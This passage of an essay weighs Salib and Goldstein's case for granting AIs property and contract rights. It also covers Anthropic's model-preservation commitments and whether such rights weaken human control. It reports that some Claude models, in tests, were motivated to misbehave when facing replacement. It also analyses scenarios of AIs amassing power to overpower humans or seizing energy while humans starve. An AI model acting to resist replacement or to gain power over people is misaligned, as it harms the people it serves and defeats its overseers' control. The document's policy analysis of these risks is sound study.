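Salib and Goldstein ignore that later gains usually count for less, and suggest that including this would generally just mean more deals were needed. But if the discount is large enough, no number of deals is enough. If each deal is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000, and attacking remains more profitable. Their argument can still hold if many deals take place every day, but it then depends on how much a year of trade is worth compared with winning a war.

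Even profitable trade doesn't guarantee peace, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking first. If trade is worth 5,001 to each side, each has to be about 99.9 per cent sure that the other will keep the peace, but if it is worth 10,000, a one in six chance that the other will do so is enough. Salib and Goldstein recommend granting the rights early, while humans could still dominate AIs, partly because giving up that advantage would be convincing evidence of good intentions.

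Salib and Goldstein don't rely on votes for this purpose. If politics is mainly a contest over public money, giving AIs votes would transfer wealth from humans to AIs, and humans would have a reason to take the votes back. Votes might still help AIs protect their property from punitive taxes. But foreign companies and many immigrants can make contracts without being able to vote, and governments rarely tax them so heavily that this right becomes worthless, because that would destroy profitable trade. Salib and Goldstein therefore make no strong prediction about whether AIs should have political rights. The comparison has limits, since a foreign company can usually take its business elsewhere and ask its own government for help, while an AI may depend on computers that humans control.

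Trade also has to remain useful to the AIs. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She pays an accountant $300 because doing them herself would cost her $500 in lost work. AIs that were short of computer chips might likewise pay humans to maintain their machines, even if the AIs could do it better. But if the AIs were short of energy, which humans also need, they would do better to take it and let humans starve. Humans would then be like workers whose labour no longer matters to a government, and would have no reason to trust an AI's promise to support them.

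The argument gives little protection to AI systems that are weak or can't bargain. Humans can control a weak system without offering it anything, and a digital mind that can suffer but can't make contracts can't use the right to make them. Salib and Goldstein suggest that private rights could improve AIs' welfare by letting them choose their own goals, but this helps only AIs that can choose.

### What Anthropic has promised its models

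Developers have begun to make promises about their models without giving the models any legal rights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every publicly released model and every model in significant internal use. It will keep them for "at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company" (quoted in Haggstrom, *On model weight preservation*). It also said it would interview models when retiring them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised these steps as going beyond anything seen at other AI companies.

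Anthropic gave safety as one reason for its promise. In tests, some Claude models had been motivated to misbehave when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. This gives models a little bargaining power, because a developer that fears such behaviour has a reason to offer them something better than deletion. But the developer can try to train the behaviour away. If it succeeds, its only remaining reason to keep the promise is concern for the models and their users.

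Anthropic still affirmed the commitments in 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that the model was retired on 5 January and was the first to go through the full retirement process. Anthropic's developer guide, *Model deprecations*, repeats the commitment to long-term preservation and the hope of making past models publicly available again. It also lists four more retirements between February and June, and a September notice that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would be retired on 30 November.

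A retired model could not enforce any of this. It owns nothing, it can't sue, and it can't detect that someone has deleted its weights when it isn't running. Employees might object or tell the press, and breaking the promise could damage Anthropic's reputation, but outsiders can't easily check whether the files still exist. If the company closed, the promised minimum would end and whoever acquired the files could decide what to do with them.

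Anthropic's promise to store model weights is credible mainly because storage is cheap. Keeping old models available to the public is much more expensive, and Anthropic has only said it hopes to do that. Laws against cruelty to animals have similarly tended to be firmer where they cost people less.

### Whether rights for AIs would weaken human control

An AI that can own property can also save, and it might eventually buy enough computing power, weapons or political influence to overpower humans. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights could free an AI from needing to trade with humans. Humans would then have no chance against it, though they might have had some if it had not been given rights.

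They answer that without rights, conflict with such a system is almost certain anyway, so rights would at worst delay it. They would also attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AIs to buy weapons or to improve themselves without human oversight, and could require them to record how they use computing power. An AI that already expects deletion has no reason to fear a fine, but one with property would have something to lose by disobeying.

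This answer depends on the payoffs in Salib and Goldstein's first table. If developers could correct most conflicting goals before a system became dangerous, conflict would no longer be almost certain, and giving AIs wealth would add a risk that humans might otherwise avoid. Salib and Goldstein also argue that granting rights too early would do little harm, because people would override those rights if AIs did something frightening. But AIs have less reason to rely on rights that people can easily override when afraid.

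Kulveit and colleagues suggest nearly the opposite policy. To preserve human influence, they would consider restricting AIs from owning assets and participating in markets, though they expect such limits to be only a stopgap. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of corporation for AIs, replies that under such limits the profits from automation might go to a few technology companies instead. Governments could tax the AIs' corporations and share the money, particularly with people who had lost their jobs. Those people would still depend on a government's willingness to keep paying them, so they would be safer if they could vote it out and AIs would obey its successor.
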